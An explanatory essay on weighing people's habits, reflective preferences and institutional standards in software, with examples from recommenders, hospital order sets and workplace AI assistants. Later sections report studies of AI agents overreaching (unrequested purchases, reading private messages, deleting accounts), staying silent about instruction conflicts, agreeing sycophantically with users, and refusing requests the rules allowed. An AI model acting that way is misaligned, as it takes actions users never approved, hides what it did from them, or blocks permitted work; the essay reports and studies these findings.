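The estimate of an item's enrichment depends heavily on how reflective the ratings are. An item with a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5 has an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. But if enrichment and temptation counted equally in ratings, the same scores would imply an enrichment of only 1.

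In simulations, including one based on real movie ratings, the method did better than recommending by clicks or ratings alone. But Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks for the movie test, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Their results show that the method can work if its assumptions hold, but the simulations don't test whether people's ratings are more reflective than their clicks.

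### Waiting for later evidence

A person's later behavior can show whether they still agree with an earlier choice. If the employee hides the checklist and opens it again a week later, she may have changed her mind, or she may have an unusual invoice. If she keeps reopening it for ordinary invoices, that would be stronger evidence against hiding it.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, developed a method that uses return visits. They assume that both impulse and usefulness bring people back to a platform, but that the effect of impulse fades faster. Each visit raises the rate of future visits by:

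i × b₁ × exp(−b₁t) + u × b₂ × exp(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since the visit, i is the average number of extra visits it triggers through impulse, and u is the average number it triggers through usefulness. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, which Agarwal and colleagues mostly set to 4 and 1 in their simulations.

Suppose one visit is mostly impulsive, with i = 0.4 and u = 0.1, and another is mostly useful, with i = 0.1 and u = 0.4. If time is in days, they raise the daily rate of visits by these amounts:

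| Time since the visit | Mostly impulsive visit | Mostly useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterward | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each visit directly triggers 0.5 extra visits on average, so the number of returns couldn't distinguish them, but the timing of the returns could. The full model adds the effects of all past visits to a base rate, and fitting it finds the values that best explain when the person came back.

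Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data makes it possible to determine how much impulse and usefulness each contribute to a person's return visits to a platform. The two effects must fade at different rates, the content must vary enough, and what the platform shows can't depend on when the person visited before. The last condition is a problem for software that constantly adapts to its users.

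Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. Its estimates of what the user found useful were poor when both effects faded at the same rate, and improved as the rates moved apart. That test used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A person who opened a program ten times every working day would take about 400 years to make that many visits. Less data may be enough for a rough estimate. They also suggest combining data from similar people, but that would make the result less personal.

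Their model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone might keep returning regardless of their experience. Required software poses a similar problem because the employee has to return to it anyway. A better signal at work might be whether she returns to something optional, such as the hidden checklist.

Later studies have used return visits on real platforms, but mainly to keep people coming back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested a system at Pinterest trained to predict whether people would return to items they had saved. In a two-month experiment with about 12 million users in each group, the system increased clicks on those items by about 1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people came back sooner after longer sessions. The longer sessions may have been more useful, or the people who had them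 may have been heavier users with stronger habits. Neither study tests whether the two-speed model can separate usefulness from impulse in real people.

Regret is another kind of later evidence. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) treats it as the loss when the option a person chose turns out worse than one they passed up. At work, it's often hard to know how the other option would have turned out. The employee will probably regret skipping the checklist if a payment goes to the wrong account, but she may not notice the time she saved on the other 999 payments.

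Lyngs and colleagues raise similar doubts in a fictional debate among technology executives. One executive proposes minimizing the regret people feel when they review their past activities. Another replies that people might have regretted the alternative even more, or might feel no regret only because they don't know what they missed.

### Confirming a preference and letting it expire

The software can show the employee its conclusion in plain words, along with the circumstances it applies to. For example, a message could read, "You usually skip the checklist for repeat invoices under $500, mostly on busy afternoons. The checklist caught two errors on such invoices last year. Should we hide it for these invoices until March?"

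She can see from this what the software has detected, what the change would cover and what she might lose. She can agree to hide the list for small repeat invoices without hiding it for new suppliers. The buttons for hiding and keeping the list should be equally easy to click, since otherwise the easier one will act as a default.

A request for confirmation can fail for the same reasons as any other prompt, so the software should treat her answer as strong evidence only if she shows signs of having considered it, such as changing the $500 limit.

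An expiry date limits the damage from a mistake and allows for changes in her work, but frequent renewals would create more prompts for her to dismiss. If the software stored 30 preferences and each expired after 90 days, she would have to renew one every three days on average. It makes sense to let harmless preferences, such as a date format, last much longer than those that affect payments. A preference could also expire early if circumstances change, such as when she moves to a new role or the company revises the checklist.

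When a preference expires, the software could ask the user whether to keep it, but she may agree out of habit. It could instead bring back a neutral screen for her next 20 payments and see what she does. That would take more of her time, but it would provide new evidence.

### Rules written in advance

Having users write rules before the work starts is another way to get a considered answer. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared such rules with two kinds of case-by-case review in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Over a simulated day, an AI agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

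One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first, or never take the action.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, while those who reviewed every action blocked 60% and those with the automated reviewer blocked 54%. After statistical adjustment, the gap between rule writers and people who reviewed every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rule writers and people with the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

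Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action without interfering with the assigned tasks, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. But they couldn't have known that in advance, and across all categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

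Before the simulation, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later faced a related action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of them the participant approved it. These participants may have given in to the prompt, or they may have decided that a specific $12 purchase was reasonable even though they disliked unrequested purchases in general. The results don't show whether people preferred what they had said earlier or what they approved in the moment.

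The study also measured whether actions went beyond the assigned task, not whether a person would endorse them. It was a simulation with no real money or data at stake. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show that writing rules caused people to approve more.

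Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that people will stick to general rules they are asked to set in advance. Yan suggests that software could use repeated decisions to propose narrower rules for users to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Such a rule would need a clear explanation and probably an expiry date.

### Is reflection a better guide?

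Most of these methods assume that a person's considered view should count for more than an impulsive choice. But people may describe who they would like to be without being willing to live that way. Anwar and colleagues mention that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film almost four hours long, on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. The wish to see it was probably real, but it was a poor guide to what to recommend on an ordinary evening.

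Similarly, the employee might say she ideally wants to complete all seven checks. If she would complete the full list for only 10% of payments but a three-item version for 80%, the shorter list might prevent more errors. Software that acted only on her stated ideal would keep showing her a list she rarely completes.

People may also say what they think others will approve of. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found news feeds based on stated preferences both more satisfying and more socially appropriate than feeds based on behavior. It's hard to know how much these judgments reflect what they want for themselves. The pressure to give an acceptable answer could be stronger at work, where an employee may worry that her manager will see what she says about safety checks.

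A deeper objection is that there may be no true preference underneath the habits. Behavioral economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this preference purification and argues that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

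In the choice model, too, subtracting the habit may not leave the employee's true preference. Suppose she chooses short notices when they come first on the screen and itemized ones when those come first. She may not have made any reasoning error whose correction would reveal which she really prefers. The V in the formula would then describe her choices on a neutral screen, but not necessarily what she "really" wants.

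In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) divides the critique into three claims and questions all of them: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues clarify what they are criticizing and accept that Hausman doesn't fully endorse it.

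A later defense, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to explain purified preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, if the employee wants to prevent payment errors, knows that the checklist prevents them and thinks it's worth the time, her wish to skip it conflicts with her other attitudes. She might resolve the conflict by using the checklist or by deciding that a few errors matter less than she thought, and neither requires a hidden self with the correct answer.

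That answer works better for the checklist than for the notices. Either notice could fit her other attitudes, so consistency alone wouldn't settle which she should prefer. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, describes a related choice between two principles. One is that what is good for people shouldn't depend on irrelevant features of the context, and the other is consumer sovereignty, which roughly means letting people's own choices decide what is good for them. If her choices change with the layout, it's hard to follow both principles.

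Endorsed preferences require reflection to give a reasonably stable answer, but they don't require an inner rational self. Software can partly test this stability by asking the employee about the checklist on two quiet days, once whether to hide it and once whether to keep it. If her answers favor the same option, the software has better grounds for acting on them. If she agrees both to hide it and to keep it, the software hasn't found a preference it can safely automate and should keep both options easy to reach.

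## Combining personal preferences with institutional best practice

The company has its own stake in the checklist, whatever the invoice employee prefers. Software could combine the two interests in at least three ways. It could average her usual behavior with the company's standard. It could follow her preferences, but only among options the company accepts. Or it could follow the standard unless she gives a reason to depart from it.

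### Why averaging is weak

A common way to average is to treat the institution's rate as if it came from a fixed number of earlier cases:

Estimate = (n × personal rate + k × institutional rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cases the person has handled, and k is the number of cases that the institutional rate counts for. Suppose a hospital guideline recommends a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors across the hospital follow the guideline for 90% of the patients it covers, but one doctor follows it for only 25%. If k is 20, the estimate for this doctor after 20 cases is:

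(20 × 25% + 20 × 90%) / 40 = 58%

After 200 cases it is:

(200 × 25% + 20 × 90%) / 220 = 31%

The evidence about the drug is the same at both points, but the doctor's accumulated habit now outweighs the standard. If the software preselects the drug only while the estimate is above 50%, it will stop after 32 cases. A larger k only delays this, because keeping the estimate above 50% would require k to exceed 125 after 200 cases and 625 after 1,000.

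The formula works well for predicting what a doctor will do, but it doesn't show what the doctor should do. If a new doctor has left out the drug for all of their first three patients, the formula predicts that they will follow the guideline 78% of the time, which is probably a better forecast than 0%.

An estimate of 58% also doesn't identify which patients should get the drug. A doctor who gave it to a random 58% of patients would be following neither the guideline nor their own judgment. And a compromise can be worse than either starting point. If company policy requires two people to approve a large payment and an employee would rather have none, the average is one approver, which removes the protection of a second opinion and still takes up the employee's time.

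### Limits and reasons

If the software lets preferences decide only among acceptable options, the hospital first removes the options it won't accept, and the doctor's preference profile ranks the rest. In the choice model, this means:

P(a) ∝ exp(V(a)) if a is acceptable, and P(a) = 0 if it isn't

Suppose the guideline accepts either of two drugs, given in the morning or the evening. The software can learn which combination the doctor likes, but it never learns to leave the drug out, even after 2,000 cases. Someone still has to get the list of acceptable options right, which is hard because the hospital can't foresee every exception, such as a bleeding patient who shouldn't get either drug.

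Asking for reasons handles exceptions better. The software proposes the drug for every patient the guideline covers, and the doctor can decline it by recording a reason that applies only to that patient. After 200 patients, this doctor would have recorded 150 reasons. If most concern a risk of bleeding, the guideline may cover patients it shouldn't, or the doctor may see unusual patients. If most are just "not needed," a colleague should probably talk to the doctor.

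People can also get into the habit of giving reasons without thinking, like the doctor who gave "x" as the reason for dismissing a kidney alert. And departing from the standard now takes more effort than following it, even when the standard is wrong.

An organization could set firm limits where mistakes cause serious harm, ask for reasons where exceptions are common, and leave matters of taste to each person.

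### Learning preferences within rules

Some limits are easier to show by example than to write down. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns in two phases. First, a teacher, such as a parent setting up a child's movie account, tells the system whether each of a series of choices is acceptable. Then the system makes recommendations and learns from the user's reactions, with no more feedback from the teacher.

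The system keeps separate estimates of what the teacher would accept and what the user would like, and chooses the option with the highest score:

Score = w × expected reward + (1 − w) × expected acceptability

The reward measures how well the user responds. The designer sets the weight on the reward, w, in advance. Suppose a horror movie has an expected reward of 0.9 for a child and an acceptability of 0.1, while a cartoon has an expected reward of 0.3 and an acceptability of 0.9. If w is 0.5, the cartoon scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. If w is 0.75, the horror movie scores higher, 0.70 to 0.45.

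So this is also a kind of averaging. It improves on the formula in the clot example because the weight on the rules doesn't shrink as the user's record grows, but a large enough reward can still outweigh a rule. For comparison, Balakrishnan and colleagues included a version that was given the rules and removed every forbidden option before choosing. With this method, which they call a constraint mask, no reward can outweigh a rule.

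They ran two simulated tests. One used real movie ratings and made-up rules about which genres were suitable for which ages. The other used real patient data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with an invented rule against giving it to patients who had two particular features. The table shows how often the system broke the rules after learning from 100,000 randomly chosen examples:

| Weight on reward (w) | Movie recommendations that broke a rule | Warfarin decisions that broke the rule |
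|---|---|---|
| Constraint mask | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 4.8% | 25% |
| 1 | 55% | 26% |

A weight of 0.5 almost eliminated violations in the movie test but prevented only about a fifth of them in the warfarin test, probably because the system could usually find an acceptable movie that was nearly as rewarding. In the warfarin test, it earned its reward by prescribing the right dose, so it lost reward whenever it followed the rule and withheld the drug. The invoice checklist is more like the warfarin test, because skipping it always saves time. A weight that works well for document formats could therefore give almost no protection to payment checks.

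The choice of examples also affected how often the system broke the warfarin rule. At a weight of 0.25, it broke the rule in 24% of decisions when its own learning algorithm picked the examples, compared with 0.8% when they were picked at random. The algorithm may have concentrated on choices it already predicted to be acceptable, and so learned little about the forbidden ones. A company that used ordinary work records as its examples could have the same problem, since employees rarely do what the rules forbid.

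If an organization can state a rule clearly, such as "verify the bank account of every new supplier," the constraint mask is the safer choice. Learning limits from examples makes more sense for judgments that are hard to put into words, such as whether an email to a customer sounds too casual.

### Learning the standard from many people

An organization can also use recorded behavior to work out what its standard should be. Hospitals traditionally write their standards by hand, often as *order sets*, which are lists of tests and treatments that a doctor can order together for one condition. Researchers have tested whether a computer could produce better lists from the orders clinicians place.

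Researchers used records from 2010 to 2013 at a teaching hospital with 1,822 clinicians. For 397 of these clinicians, fewer patients had died within 30 days than expected. They trained one model on patients seen by clinicians of all kinds and another on patients seen by the low-mortality group. They compared both models with the hospital's order sets for six common diagnoses.

Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen order that the guidelines recommend above a randomly chosen one that they don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

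| Source of the orders | Match with guidelines | Match with care of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Learning from all clinicians worked better than learning only from those with the best results, probably in part because the first model had data from 5,230 patients and the second from only 1,046. Individual quirks also cancel out more in a larger group of clinicians.

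Suppose doctors order a useful test for 70% of suitable patients on average, but their individual rates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their quirks are independent, the average across m doctors has a standard deviation of:

20 / √m

For 100 doctors, that is 2 points. A model of one doctor keeps the whole quirk, however long the record. With many doctors, no single person's record can grow until it dominates, as it can when one doctor's habits are averaged with a standard.

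A test at a hospital in Glasgow shows how far models of individual doctors can diverge. Eleven intensive care consultants separately labeled the same data, and researchers trained one model on each consultant's labels. On data from elsewhere, the average agreement between pairs of models was only 0.255, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If a preset quantity leads every doctor in a hospital to prescribe too many tablets, a model trained on their prescriptions will recommend too many as well. Comparing different groups of doctors can sometimes reveal such errors. *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* found that models trained on a service with trainees and on one without them produced similar top recommendations. This is mildly reassuring,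 though both groups could still be making the same mistake.

### Testing learned orders with doctors

A model can match guidelines well and still lead doctors to order too much. For *OrderRex clinical user testing* (2020), Kumar, Aikens and colleagues had 43 physicians each treat five simulated patients, with conditions such as meningitis and a blood clot in the lung. In three randomly chosen cases, the physicians could use a system that suggested orders based on what doctors at the hospital had ordered for similar patients. In all five cases, they could use the hospital's order sets and search for individual orders.

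A panel of physicians scored each order from −10 for very inappropriate to +10 for very appropriate. These were the main results:

| Outcome | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Orders per case | 15 | 16 | 9% more |
| Clicks per case | 56 | 49 | 10% fewer |
| Minutes per case | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5% more (could be chance) |

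The first two columns show medians, while the estimated effects adjust for differences between cases and physicians. The confidence interval for the score is about −0.4 to +0.2, so a large drop in quality is unlikely.

Physicians used the suggestions in 98% of the cases that offered them, and nearly all said the system would be useful in their jobs, which is good evidence that it was convenient. The value of the extra order per case is harder to judge. The panel's total score for each case rose slightly, so some of the additional orders were probably worthwhile, but Kumar and colleagues warn that one more order per case could add up to a large cost across a health system. They also acknowledge that such a system could lead doctors to follow practices that are "common, but not necessarily good."

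The physicians weren't treating real patients and knew that researchers were watching them. The suggestions were learned from hospital data from 2009 to 2014. If the hospital recorded similar amounts each year, two-thirds of that data was from 2012 or earlier, so the system could have missed newer treatments. Everyone saw suggestions learned from the whole hospital, so the trial didn't test suggestions learned from each doctor's own past orders, which could save more clicks but would also repeat that doctor's mistakes.

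### When people depart from the standard

When people depart from a standard, sometimes the standard needs revising. Researchers at an academic hospital examined how doctors used its 545 order sets between 2014 and 2017. When doctors opened an order set, they ordered the median item only 4.1% of the time. And 45% of the sets included at least one item that doctors ordered separately more often than from the set.

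The details suggest different remedies. The order set for heart failure didn't include aspirin, but doctors added it 8% of the time, since many patients with heart failure also have coronary artery disease. The hospital's committee saw the figures and added aspirin to the set. The joint replacement set had a layout problem. Doctors had to tick a box for severe pain before intravenous hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, appeared. In 17,250 uses of the set, they ordered the drug from it once and separately 1,043 times. A personal profile might have recorded that these doctors dislike ordering the drug from the set, when the hospital could have made it easier to find.

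Low use doesn't always mean an item should be removed from the list, however. An emergency treatment may belong there even if doctors need it for only one patient in a thousand.

Standards also go out of date. Klann, Szolovits and colleagues (2014) note in *Decision support from local data* that software based on guidelines often falls behind current knowledge and can't help with complex care that no guideline covers. Their alternative learns menus of orders from local practice. It presents the patterns in a readable form, so they propose having an expert correct the patterns before doctors use them. This seems like a sensible use of recorded behavior, because it treats common practice as a draft that may need correcting.

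The argument for following standards is also strong in some cases. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's project summary *Assessing the Relationship Between Care Processes and Clinical Decision Support* reports that order sets for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, make care more consistent and improve outcomes. *Impact of order set implementation on appropriate treatment of community-acquired pneumonia (CAP)* found that a guideline-based order set improved antibiotic prescribing, mainly because more patients were treated for the right length of time. Shorter treatment wasn't associated with worse results.

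But these benefits are easy to overestimate. At a hospital that introduced an order set for flare-ups of chronic lung disease, patients whose doctors used it stayed 1.15 days less than those whose doctors didn't. Yet when *Effectiveness of a standardized electronic admission order set for acute exacerbation* compared all patients before and after the introduction, the median stay had fallen only from 6.37 to 6.02 days, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors may have used the order set mostly for simpler cases.

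Clinicians may also depart from guidelines without making a judgment about the patient. When clinicians at a children's hospital explained why they hadn't used order sets based on guidelines, 32% didn't know about them and 20% had forgotten. Software that learned from their behavior would have recorded not knowing or forgetting as a preference.

Researchers often judge learned models by how well they predict doctors' orders, which can make common practice look better than it is. *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models* reports that one model scored 0.90 at predicting orders in the next 24 hours, compared with 0.81 for order sets. In *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), doctors went on to place 32% of the orders the model suggested, compared with 15% for order sets. These results show that the models would save doctors some searching, but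 they aren't evidence of better care, since a model that perfectly predicted a harmful habit would get a perfect score.

Even a model that predicts what happens to patients may have learned mostly from doctors' existing judgments. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data that clinicians had generated, such as charges for tests and treatments on the first day. The models predicted hospital deaths almost as well as models that used full medical records. A doctor who orders intensive treatment already suspects that the patient is in danger, and a model can detect that suspicion from the charges. If so, a prediction that matches the doctor's judgment isn't independent support for it.

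So departures are worth investigating, but they shouldn't change the standard automatically. The best evidence comes from comparing results with and without the departure, as in the experiments on overrides. Where that isn't possible, a committee can at least check whether the reasons people gave apply to other patients.

### Who should decide what is personal

Someone has to set a system's limits, which is easy in Balakrishnan and colleagues' movie example because the parent sets the rules and the child watches the movies. VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics* describes a slider that lets the parent balance the rules against the child's tastes. The method is weaker when people set rules for themselves. As Nicholas Mattei, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat, "if you can express them, you can also override them."

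Most jobs fall somewhere between these cases. The employee isn't a child, and she may know more about invoices than the managers who wrote the checklist. But suppliers and the company bear much of the cost if she is wrong. A reasonable principle is that the more a choice affects other people, and the harder a mistake is to undo, the less it should depend on one person's preference:

| Choice | Who bears most of the cost of a mistake | Who should decide |
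|---|---|---|
| Date format, or the order of the seven checks | The employee | The employee |
| Short or itemized notices | Suppliers | The employee, unless a supplier asks for details |
| Skipping some checks on small repeat invoices | The company | The finance manager, after consulting employees and looking at error rates |
| Verifying a new supplier's bank account | The company and the supplier | The company, with no personal exceptions |

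The software shouldn't decide by itself which choices are personal and which are standard. If it treats a choice as personal because people's behavior varies, it will treat skipping a safety check as a matter of taste when many people skip it. It will also make rules out of settings people simply left at the default if it treats a choice as standard because nearly everyone makes it.

Managers can get the classification wrong too. They may call something best practice because it makes employees easier to monitor, or because nobody has reviewed it for years. An employer could reduce this risk by stating the harm each limit prevents, setting a date to review it and giving employees a way to challenge it. Experts also need to discuss their judgments rather than rely on one person's opinion. In Kumar and colleagues' trial, the physicians who scored the orders agreed only moderately before they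 met to settle their differences.

Some choices may be better made by a team than by each individual. *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* found that doctors in one hospital system were moving from generic order sets toward ones designed for their specialty. A specialty's order set can reflect real differences in the work without giving every doctor a separate standard.

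### Conflicts inside workplace assistants

Current assistants already separate these sources to some extent. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has personal memory, reusable instructions from the organization and settings that administrators control. According to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, a company post from November 17 (Spataro, 2026), employees can choose between AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only those their organization's policies allow.

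Software can enforce such a limit by not offering the other models. Enforcing a priority between personal memories and organizational instructions is harder, because an assistant's language model often receives both as text and has to reconcile them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested what happens when they conflict. Each of 52 scenarios gave a model one memory about the user, one written procedure from the organization and a short task. In one scenario, the user preferred one-sentence confirmations, but the procedure required a report of at least 300 words.

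Pandey ran the scenarios on three open-weight models, first with no rule about which source should win and then with an instruction that the organization's procedure must always take precedence. This is how often the two stronger models followed the procedure:

| Conflict over | Llama-3.3-70B, no rule | Llama-3.3-70B, with rule | GPT-OSS-20B, no rule | GPT-OSS-20B, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
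| Facts | 81% | 87% | 88% | 100% |
| Format | 32% | 83% | 87% | 97% |
| Steps to follow | 84% | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| Permission to act | 97% | 97% | 28% | 90% |

Without the rule, Llama-3.3-70B mostly followed the user on format and the organization on everything else, which is close to what many employers would want. But in conflicts over facts or steps, all three models followed the procedure more often when it appeared closer to the task, and an employer wouldn't want a payment check to depend on the order of the text.

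The results on permission show why an organization's rules shouldn't automatically override a user's preferences. In these scenarios, the user's memory prohibited an action, such as deleting accounts, that the procedure required. GPT-OSS-20B usually held back until Pandey added the general rule, which made it go ahead 90% of the time. Pandey argues that when an action is hard to reverse, the more restrictive instruction is the safer default, whether it comes from the user or the organization. That seems right for most deletions and payments, although delay can also do harm, as when a hospital patient needs urgent treatment.

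In 89% of all runs, the models didn't mention the conflict, partly because they usually called a software tool without writing a message. A user who never learns of a conflict can't correct the result. But Pandey's word-matching method could have missed some explanations. The scenarios were also artificial and all written by one person, and the models were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so current assistants may handle such conflicts better.

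*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that file-based memory helped assistants keep up with changes in a user's preferences, but not keep personal and work preferences separate. When one user asked the assistant in a personal session to handle one task at a time, the preference carried over to work. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), adding personal memory raised the rate at which agents inappropriately agreed with users from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. An assistant that remembers the employee's low opinion of the checklist might be less likely to tell her when she needs to use it.

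Storing an organization's rules in a separate memory appears to help an agent follow them. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) compared three versions of an agent on ten scenarios, running each four times. The basic version complied with policy in 30% of runs. A version that searched the organization's documents complied in 70% to 80%, depending on the model, and one with a structured memory of the rules complied in 88% to 95%. Most of the last version's errors were refusals of requests that the rules allowed, which shows that a standard can be too strong. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few scenarios.

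Better memory can't help if the assistant lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines actions that look normal and have the user's approval but break a policy because of information the agent doesn't have, such as the true identity of a document's recipient. Suppose a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and haven't been verified, but only the payment system records this. The assistant could follow the employee's preferences and all its instructions and still prepare a payment to the unverified account. The company should therefore put the check in the payment system, where it can block the payment regardless of what the assistant has learned about the employee.
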